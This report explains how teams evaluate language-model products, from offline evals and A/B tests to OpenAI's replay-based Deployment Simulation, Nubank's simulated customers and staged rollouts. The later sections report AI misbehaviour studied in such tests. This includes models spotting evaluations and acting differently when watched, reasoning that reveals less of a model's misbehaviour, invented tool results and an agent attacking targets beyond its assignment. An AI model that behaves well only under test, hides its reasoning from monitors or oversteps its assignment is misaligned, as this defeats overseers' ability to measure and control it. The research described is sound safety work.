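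A score doesn't settle the decision either. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on language models. Twelve began with "vibe checks", informal trials to see whether the answers feel right. Only three used LLM judges. Seventeen had trouble turning their results into improvements, often because they couldn't tell whether the prompt, the model or the document search had caused a bad score. One had asked colleagues what they would do if the product scored 0.5 for groundedness, which measures how far the documents it retrieved support its answers. None of them would say whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product.

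Both studies recruited participants largely through professional networks and describe practice in 2025, so the percentages may not apply to teams today. But a team that hasn't decided how it would act on a score is far from ready to use that score in place of an experiment.

Even companies with plenty of both kinds of evidence may want to keep running A/B tests. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* (May 2026) reports that about 12% of the company's A/B tests end with the release of a successful change. Teams roll back about 42% of the experiments they launch because something other than the main measure got worse, such as the crash rate or the length of listening sessions. Offline tests had flagged none of these problems. Changes that failed offline would probably not have reached an A/B test, so these figures don't show how many problems offline tests catch. Still, Spotify would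 have released many harmful changes if it had relied on offline tests alone.

### Why an accurate judge is not enough

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, works out what a team would have to know before it could skip the A/B test. Teams usually validate an offline test by checking that its LLM judge agrees with human graders. In the invented shop, the graders would probably have agreed with the judge that the replies listing every refund condition were better. Both would have been right about the replies, but the shop resolved fewer requests after the change, so their agreement would not have shown whether to release it.

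Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, measures the amount of evidence by the number of past changes, not the number of graded replies. Each past change provides one pair of numbers: how far it moved the offline score and how far it moved the live outcome in an A/B test. Grading another thousand replies makes the offline number more precise but doesn't add a pair. The team needs many pairs from changes similar to the one it is considering.

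This approach comes from clinical trials. It can take years to learn whether a cancer drug prolongs life, so researchers look for a surrogate endpoint, an earlier measurement such as tumour size that can stand in for survival. Even if patients with smaller tumours live longer, a drug that shrinks tumours may not prolong life, because it may also do damage that tumour size doesn't reveal. To test a surrogate, statisticians check across many trials whether the treatments with larger effects on it also had larger effects on survival. In Schultzberg's version, each product change takes the place of a trial.

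An older criterion, proposed by the statistician Ross Prentice in 1989, requires that a treatment affect the outcome only through the surrogate. Schultzberg proves that a surrogate can meet this criterion in every trial and still be useless for predicting the next one. Suppose every change to an agent affects customers only by making its replies longer, but the longer replies help customers after half of the changes and annoy them after the other half. Length explains the whole effect of each change, but if the next change also lengthens replies, the odds that it will help customers are still 50:50.

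### Measuring the link through the noise

Schultzberg's running example is a support agent like the invented shop's, with the same live outcome. Every change to the agent has a true offline effect, measurable with unlimited test questions, and a true live effect, measurable with an unlimited A/B test. Offline effects average +0.5 percentage points and typically vary by 2 points around that average. Live effects average +0.05 points and typically vary by 0.3. The squared correlation between the two is 0.6, so offline effects account for 60% of the variation in live effects.

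However, both tests only estimate the true effects. The offline test is typically off by 1 point because it has a limited number of questions, and the A/B test is typically off by 0.3 because it has a limited number of users. This noise makes the link between offline and live effects look much weaker than it is.

| | True effects | Added by noise | What the team observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of offline effects | 4 | 1 | 5 |
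| Variance of live effects | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Covariance (how far the two move together) | 0.465 | 0 | 0.465 |
| Squared correlation | 0.60 | | 0.24 |

The squared correlation is the covariance squared, divided by the product of the two variances. For the true effects, that is 0.465² ÷ (4 × 0.09), or 0.60. For the observed effects, it is 0.465² ÷ (5 × 0.18), or 0.24. Noise increases both variances but doesn't change the covariance on average, because the random error from choosing test questions is independent of the random error from choosing users. Such noise may partly explain the weak correlations for GitHub Copilot.

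A team can largely correct for the noise in its tests by estimating it from the number of questions or users in each test, subtracting it from the observed variances, and recalculating. The corrected figure is right on average for large collections of past changes, but it can still be inaccurate for collections of realistic size. In one set of simulations with 200 past changes and noise as large as the real variation, estimates of a true value of 0.5 were typically off by 0.17.

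The correction can also fail badly if the records include only changes that passed an earlier offline check. In one of Schultzberg's examples, it gives a squared correlation of 1 when the true value is 0.6. Nubank's record has this problem because its team dropped unpromising versions before customers saw them. A different correction works for such records, but only if the team knows what the earlier check was.

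### Release, reject or run the A/B test

Once the team has estimated the link, it can use a new offline result to estimate the probability of harm, meaning a live effect of zero or below. In the example, the best prediction of the live effect is 0.05 + 0.093 × (offline gain − 0.5), where 0.093 is the covariance divided by the observed offline variance (0.465 ÷ 5). Live effects scatter around this prediction by about 0.22 points.

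A change that gains 2 points offline has a predicted live effect of +0.19 points. The prediction's typical error is larger than that, so the change still has about a 19% chance of doing harm. A gain of 2.94 points raises the predicted effect to +0.28 points and lowers the chance of harm to 10%. A team that accepts a 10% risk would therefore release any change that gains more than 2.94 points offline. It would reject any change that loses more than 3.02 points, which has less than a 10% chance of helping, and run an A/B test on everything in between.

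The team would release about 14% of its changes on offline results alone and reject 6%, leaving 80% to test. A change at the release threshold has a 10% risk of doing harm, but only about 5% of all the changes released without a test would do harm. The untested releases would add an average of 0.38 points to the resolution rate, compared with 0.05 for all changes.

A stronger link lowers the threshold, though not as much as a team might hope.

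| True squared correlation | Release above | Released untested | Rejected untested | A/B tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +4.84 points | 3% | Under 1% | 97% |
| 0.6 | +2.94 points | 14% | 6% | 80% |
| 0.9 | +1.85 points | 27% | 16% | 57% |

Even when offline effects account for 90% of the variation in live ones, the team would still have to test more than half of its changes live. Most changes have small effects, and it is hard to be sure whether a small effect is positive or negative. Adding test questions helps somewhat by reducing offline noise. In the main example, halving that noise lowers the threshold from 2.94 to 2.36 points.

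These figures assume that the team knows the true link between offline and live results. In Schultzberg's simulations, teams estimated that link from past changes and set a release rule meant to keep the risk to 5%. With 100 past changes, one team in five ended up with a rule that exceeded that limit. With 400, 6% did. Booking.com's published comparison had 23 changes and GitHub Copilot's had 20, so neither company could have set a reliable threshold from those records.

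The rule also limits only how often a release does harm, not how much, so a tiny loss counts the same as a disastrous one. It covers only the outcome used in the calculation, so a team at Spotify could follow it for its main measure and still release changes that cause crashes or shorter sessions, which now lead to rollbacks.

### A judge that treats two versions differently

Adding questions to an offline test reduces the noise in its results. An LLM judge can also make errors that more questions don't reduce, and these matter most when they affect one version more than the other.

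Suppose the judge passes 90% of good replies (its sensitivity) and fails 95% of bad ones (its specificity). The old version of an agent gives good replies to 63% of requests and the new one to 65%, a true gain of 2 points. If the judge is equally accurate on both, it passes 58.55% of the old replies and 60.25% of the new ones. The measured gain is therefore 1.7 points, slightly less than the true gain. If every gain shrinks in the same proportion, measured gains are linked to the live outcome just as strongly as true gains are, and the team can still use that link.

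If the judge is slightly biased against the new version's style, it might pass only 87% of that version's good replies. It would then pass 58.3% of all the new version's replies (0.65 × 0.87 + 0.35 × 0.05), and the true gain of 2 points would appear as a loss of 0.25 points. Adding test questions would make the team more confident in this wrong result.

The bias can also favour the new version. Language models tend to prefer their own outputs, so a team that switches to the model it uses as the judge might see a false gain. A prompt edit is less likely to cause this problem, so the errors can differ systematically between kinds of change.

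The team can correct the bias by having people label replies from both versions and calculating the judge's accuracy on each. To estimate the difference in sensitivity to within 3 points either way, people would have to grade roughly 1,400 randomly chosen replies from each version, which is much of the work the judge was meant to avoid. If the team knows only that the judge's accuracy differs by no more than 3 points between versions, an observed loss of 0.25 points could reflect anything from a true loss of 3.8 points to a true gain of 3.2.

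### Mixing different kinds of change

When a team has few past A/B tests and combines them all, from small prompt edits to new models, the combined data can show a correlation between offline and live results that doesn't exist for any one kind of change. Suppose new models usually do well both offline and live, cost-cutting changes usually do badly on both, and the size of the offline gain doesn't predict the live effect within either group. A chart of all the changes together would still show live results rising with offline results. In a similar example, Schultzberg gets a squared correlation of 0.81 by combining two groups that each have a true value of zero.

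The team would then release changes based on a link that doesn't apply to them. In a simulation where the link was strong in one group of changes (0.72) and weak in the other (0.02), the combined value was 0.27. A rule based on the combined records, with a 5% limit on risk, released about a tenth of the changes in the weak group, and 10.6% of those released did harm. A rule for the weak group alone would have sent every change in that group to an A/B test.

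*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Meta in which a score estimated from an assistant's reply whether the user would come back within six hours. The researchers compared the score's predictions with A/B tests of how much people used the assistant. In eight experiments, the score made 32 firm predictions about pairs of models from different capability tiers, and 31 were in the wrong direction. It made another 40 about pairs from the same tier, and none were in the wrong direction; the A/B tests confirmed 23 and found no significant difference for the other 17.

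Before the experiments began, Meta's researchers had built and fixed a formula that combined the score with a few facts about each change, including whether the new model came from a higher or lower tier. It made no predictions in the wrong direction. The evidence is weaker than the number of predictions suggests, because many of them came from the same experiments and the researchers decided to split the results by tier only afterwards. The formula was barely better than the raw score for models in the same tier, so its main benefit came from treating a change of tier as a different kind of change.

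### Auditing releases that skipped the test

A rule that worked last year may stop working, and following it makes this hard to notice. In the support-agent example, the team would measure live effects only for changes that scored between −3.02 and +2.94 points offline. If its engineers gradually learn which kinds of answers the judge scores highly, the changes with the largest offline gains may help customers least, and the team would not measure their live effects.

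Schultzberg simulated this with a team that considers 150 changes per period. From the seventh period on, true offline gains beyond 2 points produced smaller and smaller live effects. The team kept releasing about 19 changes per period without a test, and 31% of them did harm, although the rule was supposed to limit this to 10%. A statistical alarm on the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of the simulated runs.

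The remedy is an audit experiment, in which the team randomly picks some of the changes it would otherwise release without an A/B test and runs one on them. The choice is random because engineers might otherwise pick the changes they already doubted. If the rule still works, the audited changes should improve the live outcome by 0.38 points on average, so a clearly lower average is a warning.

When the simulated team audited 40% of these releases, it detected the problem in 96% of runs, usually within three or four periods. Harmful releases after the problem began fell from 59 per run to 23. The audits run alongside the release, so they don't delay it. The rule saves the team about 28 A/B tests in every 150 changes, but the audits add back about eight. The team can also audit some of the changes it would reject.

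### A trial on Upworthy headlines

Schultzberg tried the method on real experiments from Upworthy, an American website that showed randomly chosen readers different headlines for the same article. Excluding tests with a known fault in the random assignment or too few views left 183, each supplying one headline change. For the offline test, GPT-4o mini rated every headline five times, from 0 to 100, on how clearly it told readers what they would get. The live outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

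The ratings and the click rates were both fairly precise, so noise could have lowered the squared correlation by only about a third. Even corrected for noise, it was 0.023, which means gains in clarity accounted for about 2% of the variation in live effects. At a 10% risk, the threshold for releasing a headline was a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale. No headline therefore qualified for release under the rule, and every one would have gone to an A/B test.

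The rule should behave this way when the link is weak, but a weak link was likely from the start. A headline can win clicks by holding back the point of the article, and the judge marked headlines down for that. A judge that tried to predict clicks might have done better. Schultzberg also divided the headlines into ten kinds of change, but each had only 9 to 27 examples, too few to show whether clarity mattered more for some kinds than others. A headline is also much simpler than an AI agent. For changes to Kuaishou's recommendation system, Jiang and colleagues' correctness score had a squared correlation of 0.55 with live results, even without correction for noise.

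### The assumptions that matter most

Schultzberg says the strongest assumption is that the next change comes from the same population as the past ones. A team can break this assumption without noticing by moving to a new model or serving a new group of customers. A team that used to test its first idea also breaks it if it now submits the best-scoring of twenty wordings, because part of that score is luck.

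Schultzberg simulated failures of several of the other assumptions, one at a time, but did not directly simulate a failure of that one. In each case below, the team had 200 past changes and aimed for a risk of at most 10%.

| What is wrong | Released untested | Harmful among those released |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.7% | 5.2% |
| True effects include more extreme values than the model expects | 13.1% | 6.0% |
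| The team understates the noise in its tests by 20% | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| Offline and live errors have a correlation of 0.5 | 31.1% | 11.6% |
| One change in five comes from a hidden group with a weaker link | 3.9% | 26.2% |

Understating the noise makes the team too cautious, so it runs some unnecessary A/B tests, but this doesn't hurt users. Correlated errors are more dangerous. They can arise if an LLM judge scores the same live conversations that the A/B test measures, because an unusually easy batch of customers then raises both results. The link between them looks almost perfect, and the team releases twice as many changes as it should.

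The hidden group does the most damage. In that simulation, the team estimated the overall correlation almost exactly (0.34, against a true 0.33), but more than a quarter of its untested releases still did harm. An accurate estimate of the overall correlation is therefore not enough to justify skipping the test. The team also has to know that the correlation holds for the changes with the largest offline gains, and random audits are the most direct way to check. In a plain-language version, *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?* (2026), Schultzberg concedes that the assumptions are hard to verify and can change over time.

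The teams that would gain the most from skipping A/B tests are often the least able to meet these conditions. A start-up with few users would save the most time, but it lacks the past experiments needed to estimate the link between offline and live results. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* makes a similar point about replacing an experiment's users with language models, which it calls "least justified precisely when it offers the most benefit".

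A company that does have the records can use them with less risk to decide which changes to test. Meta uses its formula this way and still relies on A/B tests to decide what to launch. A wrong prediction then wastes a place in the testing queue or delays a good idea, but it doesn't put a harmful version in front of every user. The choice of offline test matters here too. Li and colleagues compared the formula with five other offline tests used at Meta, a mix of model-based judges and rule-based checks. A/B tests confirmed 73% of the formula's firm predictions, but no more than 45% of those from any other test.

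## Can live behaviour be forecast by replaying recorded traffic?

A team can make an offline test more like live use by building it from past user conversations. In a replay, the team feeds recordings of these to a new model to see how it would have answered. A shadow test does much the same with live requests as they arrive, but a replay needs only an archive and can run long before release.

OpenAI uses replay to forecast how often a new model will misbehave, a method it announced in June 2026 as Deployment Simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested it on four releases of ChatGPT's "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

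### How Deployment Simulation works

Suppose a user asked ChatGPT five questions about a tax form. The researchers' program picks one of the user's messages at random, say the third. It deletes everything after that message, including the old model's reply to it. The candidate model then writes its own reply.

An automated audit searches many such replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the researchers' list. The researchers add any new kinds, then finalise the grading instructions for each kind. An LLM judge marks the replies, and the rate at which it flags each kind is the forecast, for example 40 in 100,000 for harassment. After release, the same judge marks a sample of the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates. If the judge misses half of all harassment in both samples, the forecast could look accurate even though the true rate is twice as high.

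Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task.

### How close the forecasts came

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the best evidence because the researchers registered them before looking at the live results. They registered the first set on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team saw the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

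OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5 across all three models. If the live rate were 10 per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. Some errors were far larger, as these results for GPT-5.4 show. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
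|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had run a search. The forecast rate was 21 times too low, so it would have been more accurate to assume that GPT-5.4 would do this as often as GPT-5.2. But the forecast that the rate of invented tool results would triple was correct.

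Williams and colleagues' main registered hypothesis was that their simulation's forecasts would be more accurate than assuming that nothing changes from one model to the next. The results did not support it (p = 0.66). The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer for eight. But that comparison favours the simulation, because it includes only behaviours for which the no-change assumption is wrong by at least that factor.

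The simulation predicted the direction of large changes better than OpenAI's existing test set, "Challenging Prompts", which consists of real conversations chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. Over the three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them and Challenging Prompts for seven. Three of the test set's six failures were on extremism, where neither model gave any unsafe replies in the test, so it showed no difference between them. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the test set nine.

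A team can't know before release which rates will change a lot, so it needs to know how far to trust a forecast of a large change. In the paper's rounded figures for disallowed content, the simulation predicted that a rate would change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 cases, and it got the direction right in 10 of them. Such forecasts can help a team decide what to examine more closely, though this evidence comes from only three releases.

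To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own traffic with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the live rates. The largest errors remained, so most of the problem came from the simulation rather than from the use of older conversations. Without the simulation problem, the biggest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that they ran the model differently from the live product, which they say they have since fixed. In the system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report published with that model, OpenAI repeated the check with GPT-5.5 and still found a median error of a factor of 1.5.

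That system card mostly compares two replays, one with the old model and one with the new. Any fault that affects both equally cancels out, so the change in a rate can be more reliable than the rate itself.

The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has had one success, with calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues showed that a replay would have revealed it before release. They already knew about it when they showed this, and it was fairly common, so the result is limited evidence that the audit would catch subtler misbehaviour. Their search of GPT-5.4's live conversations found no new kinds of misbehaviour.

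### Coding agents and invented tool results

Replaying a coding agent is harder than replaying a chat. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and the results depend on files and services that have changed since the recording. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to forecast.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tool results. They gave it a record of the original agent's run, so that it could return the same result for the same call, and a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands. It could also look up past tool calls and read from network services without changing anything. They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. They showed a judge model a real run and a simulated one and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated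 run 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these aids and 49.5% when it had them, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

A replayed run can look real without leading to the same behaviour as live use, so a more important test is whether replaying a model reproduces its live rate of misbehaviour. OpenAI found that the replayed and live rates for GPT-5.4 agreed to just about within the margin of error on coding tasks, all from the subset for which it had the full state of the code. The original run is also less useful when the new model takes a different approach, because more of the results then have to be made up.

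According to the GPT-5.6 system card, replays of recorded traffic predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI says its monitoring of staff use then found increases similar in size to those predicted.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the newest use of the method, on 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. But it judged the models by their written reasoning, and the card also reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's does. Some of the difference could therefore come from Astra writing less about its misbehaviour.

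### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters especially for safety because a model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested could pass every safety test and then misbehave with users.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it classifies as real and in none that it classifies as tests. If it classifies 5% of live conversations as tests, it will misbehave in 0.95% of live conversations. Replayed conversations will give the same rate if the model also classifies 5% of them as tests. If it classifies 95% of written test conversations as tests, they will give a rate of 0.05%, one-nineteenth of the live rate.

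Williams and colleagues measured awareness in three ways, all with GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a transcript came from a test or from real use. They searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). They also searched that reasoning for "metagaming" (any reasoning about how it will be graded or monitored).

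| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live ChatGPT traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Written tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench coding problems | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The first column measures whether the model can spot a test when asked, not whether it notices unprompted. The separate copy often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Some live conversations looked like tests because users were trying out the model or doing homework.

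Training can make a model more aware that it is being tested, even when that isn't the aim. OpenAI found that as its o3 model learned to solve harder problems, the share of its responses on alignment tests that explicitly mentioned such tests rose from 2% to 20.6%. The training included no alignment tests.

Such remarks later became less common. In one test, which gave the model a reason to falsify records, metagaming dropped from 54.9% to 2.7% between this stage of training and release, and bad behaviour dropped from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had learned not to write down its thoughts about being watched.

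Replay has looked less convincing with newer models. In the coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of replayed runs and Sol's in 2.8%, against 0.76% in the original traffic. That traffic came from a mix of other models, so OpenAI regards its real-or-simulated comparison as more informative. In that comparison, the judge picked Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time. Excluding every task where either model showed awareness, OpenAI still counted about 57% fewer serious flags for Astra than for Sol. That is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out awareness that the models did not write down. A cleaner test would compare Astra's replayed runs with its own live ones.

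Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of runs on its written tests, depending on how long the model could think. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour on those tests were not substantial evidence either way.

Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. In simulated cybersecurity exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not say whether it could use the internet. Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that nothing is real, the exercises exaggerate the danger. The institute is running further experiments to find out.

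### Can outsiders use public conversations?

OpenAI can replay ChatGPT traffic because it holds the recordings. A companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), uses WildChat instead, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to let the collectors publish their chats. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five newer OpenAI models and compared the results with live rates for 19 kinds of misbehaviour.

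Replaying WildChat conversations forecast live behaviour better than their age would suggest. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues report that forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Replaying WildChat produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at roughly the live rate, although the old conversations contained no examples of it.

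But individual forecasts could be badly wrong. To cover 95% of them, Sheahan and Carroll had to allow for errors of up to about 11 times in either direction. Forecasts from WildChat were worst on the six behaviours most closely tied to agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The paper reports raw errors on these about 37 times as large as on the rest. This must be a different measure from the average error of 3.6 times for all eight kinds of dishonesty and similar misbehaviour, which include those six. A few behaviours that hardly ever occurred in one of the datasets could produce such a large ratio.

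Some of the loss comes from the conversations themselves, which contain little of the long, tool-based work that people now give to agents. About two-thirds of those sampled had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting.

Outsiders also usually can't see a model's full reasoning. When the researchers hid it from their judge, the average error on those eight behaviours rose from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, and forecasts of concealed uncertainty worsened most. A real outside audit would be harder still, because the researchers ran the models with OpenAI's full production safety systems, while an outsider would often have only the API. Wang and colleagues found that API scores differ from those in the chat product.

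Sheahan and Carroll used APIs to compare 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, using GPT-5.4 to judge misalignment. Their ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, across the 11 models that both methods covered. Both methods may be picking up everyday faults such as weak handling of uncertainty, so their agreement doesn't show that WildChat prompts can reveal rare, dangerous behaviour. The researchers also had no live data from the companies other than OpenAI, and an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models.

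### Nubank's simulated customers

Simulated customers can respond to a new agent's replies, which recorded customers can't, but they often differ from real people. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank uses simulated customers to choose which agents to try in a live A/B test. A program called Snowglobe generates customers with different problems and ways of writing. It also simulates the results of the agent's tool calls and keeps them consistent, so a card's status can't change between two checks unless something has happened to the card.

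The researchers first checked the simulation against four versions of the card-delivery agent that customers had already used. For each version, they took 250 simulated and 1,000 real conversations and had LLM judges apply the same five checks to both. The simulation ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. The correlation of 0.74 is weak evidence, because with only four versions it would have to reach 0.95 to be statistically significant. LLM judges also produced both sets of scores, so the comparison can't show whether the simulation predicts what customers think.

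A simpler simulator, in which one language model played the customer and another simulated the tools, did much worse. It ranked the version that performed best live last, and its correlation was −0.09. A team that builds a quick simulator and trusts its ranking could therefore drop its best agent.

Nubank then used Snowglobe to develop a new agent that handled more kinds of card problem. Of the engineers' four revisions to the first version, three made unnecessary handovers to humans more common, and the fourth cut them from 22.4% to 16.0% of simulated conversations. Nubank A/B tested that version against the old card-delivery agent. The share of customers who got help without a human rose by 4.9 points, and the satisfaction score rose by 36.7.

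This live improvement is large, but it doesn't show how well the simulated improvement carried over, because the simulation compared two versions of the new agent, while the A/B test compared the new agent with its predecessor. Nubank also didn't test the three rejected revisions on customers.

A second A/B test evaluated a new model. The engineers ran 29 configurations of freely downloadable models through more than 16,000 simulated conversations and chose a version of Qwen3.5. In simulation, it failed a check on retrieving information 35.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% for the existing model, and the engineers reduced these failures before the live test by improving the prompt. In live use, the share of customers helped without a human rose by 8.8 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction.

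The simulation also caught failed tool calls and a server set up without the software that reads tool calls. But because the tools were simulated, it could not test Nubank's own backend systems, their speed, or the lasting effects of an agent's actions. The live test showed that the slowest replies had become 25% faster, which the simulation could not measure.

The simulated customers also wrote much more, typically 111 words over six messages, while real customers wrote 19 words over three. Nubank's specialists correctly identified 84% of the real conversations and 70% of the simulated ones.

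Nubank took an average of 21 days per version for the old agent and about four for the new one. Simulation probably helped, since simulating 100 conversations took less than ten minutes. But the new agent also started from the old one's prompts and tools, so we can't credit simulation with all the time saved.

### What recorded conversations leave out

Deployment Simulation stops after one reply, so it can measure what a model writes but not what the user does next. In the invented shop, a replay would have shown agent A listing every refund condition, but not customers reading the list and asking for a human. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful benefit from simulating more turns, but they were forecasting misbehaviour, not whether users got what they needed.

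The old model also shaped the conversation before that reply. If the old model asked for the order number, the new model starts with the number in the conversation, even if it would have forgotten to ask. Over many turns, the conversation might have gone quite differently with the new model. Replaying GPT-5.2's conversations instead of GPT-5.4's own added only a modest error, but those two models worked in similar ways within the same product.

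A new product has no traffic to replay. A shop that has only answered emails can't use them to test a telephone agent properly, and a chatbot that gains a new tool will get requests that nobody made before. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence that the method works when a model's abilities change suddenly.

Users' behaviour can also change without a new product. For a typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more over the weeks a single model was in use than from one model to the next. Some of that variation came from changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions, not from users. The researchers used conversations from a long period but now think the most recent ones might give better forecasts.

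Replay can't easily find rare failures either. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages, so it still needs written tests and people who deliberately try to make the model fail.

Privacy limits what a company can replay, even from its own records. OpenAI's ChatGPT forecasts left out business accounts, temporary chats, the API and anyone who had not allowed the company to use their data to improve models. They also excluded conversations with attached files, for technical reasons. A law firm that uses ChatGPT to read contracts would learn little from these forecasts about its own risk.

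Removing personal details can also distort the results. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI said that this step may have made its judge wrongly flag replies as containing fabricated facts, and may have affected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 differently. If it did affect them differently, the error would not cancel out when OpenAI compares the two models.

Outsiders also depend on the company to check its forecasts, because the conversations are private. OpenAI published a detailed check for GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.5, it said a fair check was not feasible because it had changed the simulation too much since making the forecasts.

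## How are systems tested on live traffic, and how much evidence is enough?

A replay stops before the customer can answer, so a team can learn how customers will react to the new version only by letting some of them use it. Teams usually introduce it in stages, starting with few or no customers and continuing only if nothing serious goes wrong.

Suppose the invented shop's improved agent now resolves 70% of requests and handles 2,000 conversations a day. The team wants to replace the agent's model with a newer one. A reasonable plan might look like this.

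| Stage | Who is exposed | What it can show | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow test for three days | No customers | Crashes, slow replies, replies that break the refund policy | Frequent crashes, or more policy errors than the old version makes |
| Canary release to 5% of customers for two days | About 200 conversations | Faults that affect many customers, such as a broken tool | A refund to the wrong person, or a jump in handovers to staff |
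| A/B test on half of customers for two weeks | About 14,000 conversations | Whether the resolution rate has moved by two points or more | A fall in the resolution rate beyond a limit set in advance |
| Wider rollout to 80%, then 95% of customers | Nearly everyone | Strain on staff and servers, rarer faults | Longer waits for staff, or a run of similar complaints |
| Continued monitoring | Everyone | Changes that come after the release | An alarm that the team can't explain |

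The shadow test comes first because the old agent still answers every customer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends the same order for safety-critical systems and advises against a full release until the team has tested its monitoring and its rollback procedure.

In the canary release, the new version's mistakes reach customers for the first time. If it fails ten more customers per hundred than the old version, a two-day canary leaves about 20 extra people without an answer, compared with about 400 if everyone received the new version for those two days. Commey recommends giving a changed prompt 5% to 10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours, and rolling back immediately if user satisfaction or the share of replies that follow the rules falls.

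Two days is too short to measure the resolution rate, because the team has to wait seven days to see whether customers get in touch again. Until then, it has to watch faster signals, such as handovers, failed tool calls and response times. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, suggests rolling back automatically if the pattern of tool calls becomes abnormal. For example, an agent that suddenly stops looking up orders is probably broken, and the team can notice this without grading any replies.

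Somebody also needs the authority to stop the test. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, adds that an agent that can edit its own prompts or memory must not do so during the canary. Otherwise, customers are no longer using the version that passed the offline tests. Lonkar's framework is a proposal that nobody has yet tried on a real agent.

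The wider rollout can reveal effects that an A/B test hides. In the A/B test, both groups of customers share the same human staff. If the new version hands over more conversations to staff, customers in both groups wait longer, so the comparison understates the harm. Keeping the last 5% of customers on the old version for a month or two also lets the team check whether the improvement lasts.

### Agents that take actions

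The shop's agent can issue refunds, cancel orders and send emails. If a shadow copy had the same access, a customer who asked for one refund might get two. Without that access, the copy may be unable to finish a task, because an agent often needs the result of one action to choose the next. If the copy can't cancel an order, it never receives the confirmation, so the team won't find out whether it would then have refunded the right amount.

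One solution is to let the copy read live orders while software intercepts every change it tries to make. When the copy attempts a refund, the software records the attempt and returns a fake confirmation so the copy can continue. This tests whether the agent chooses the right refund, but not whether the payment system would have accepted it.
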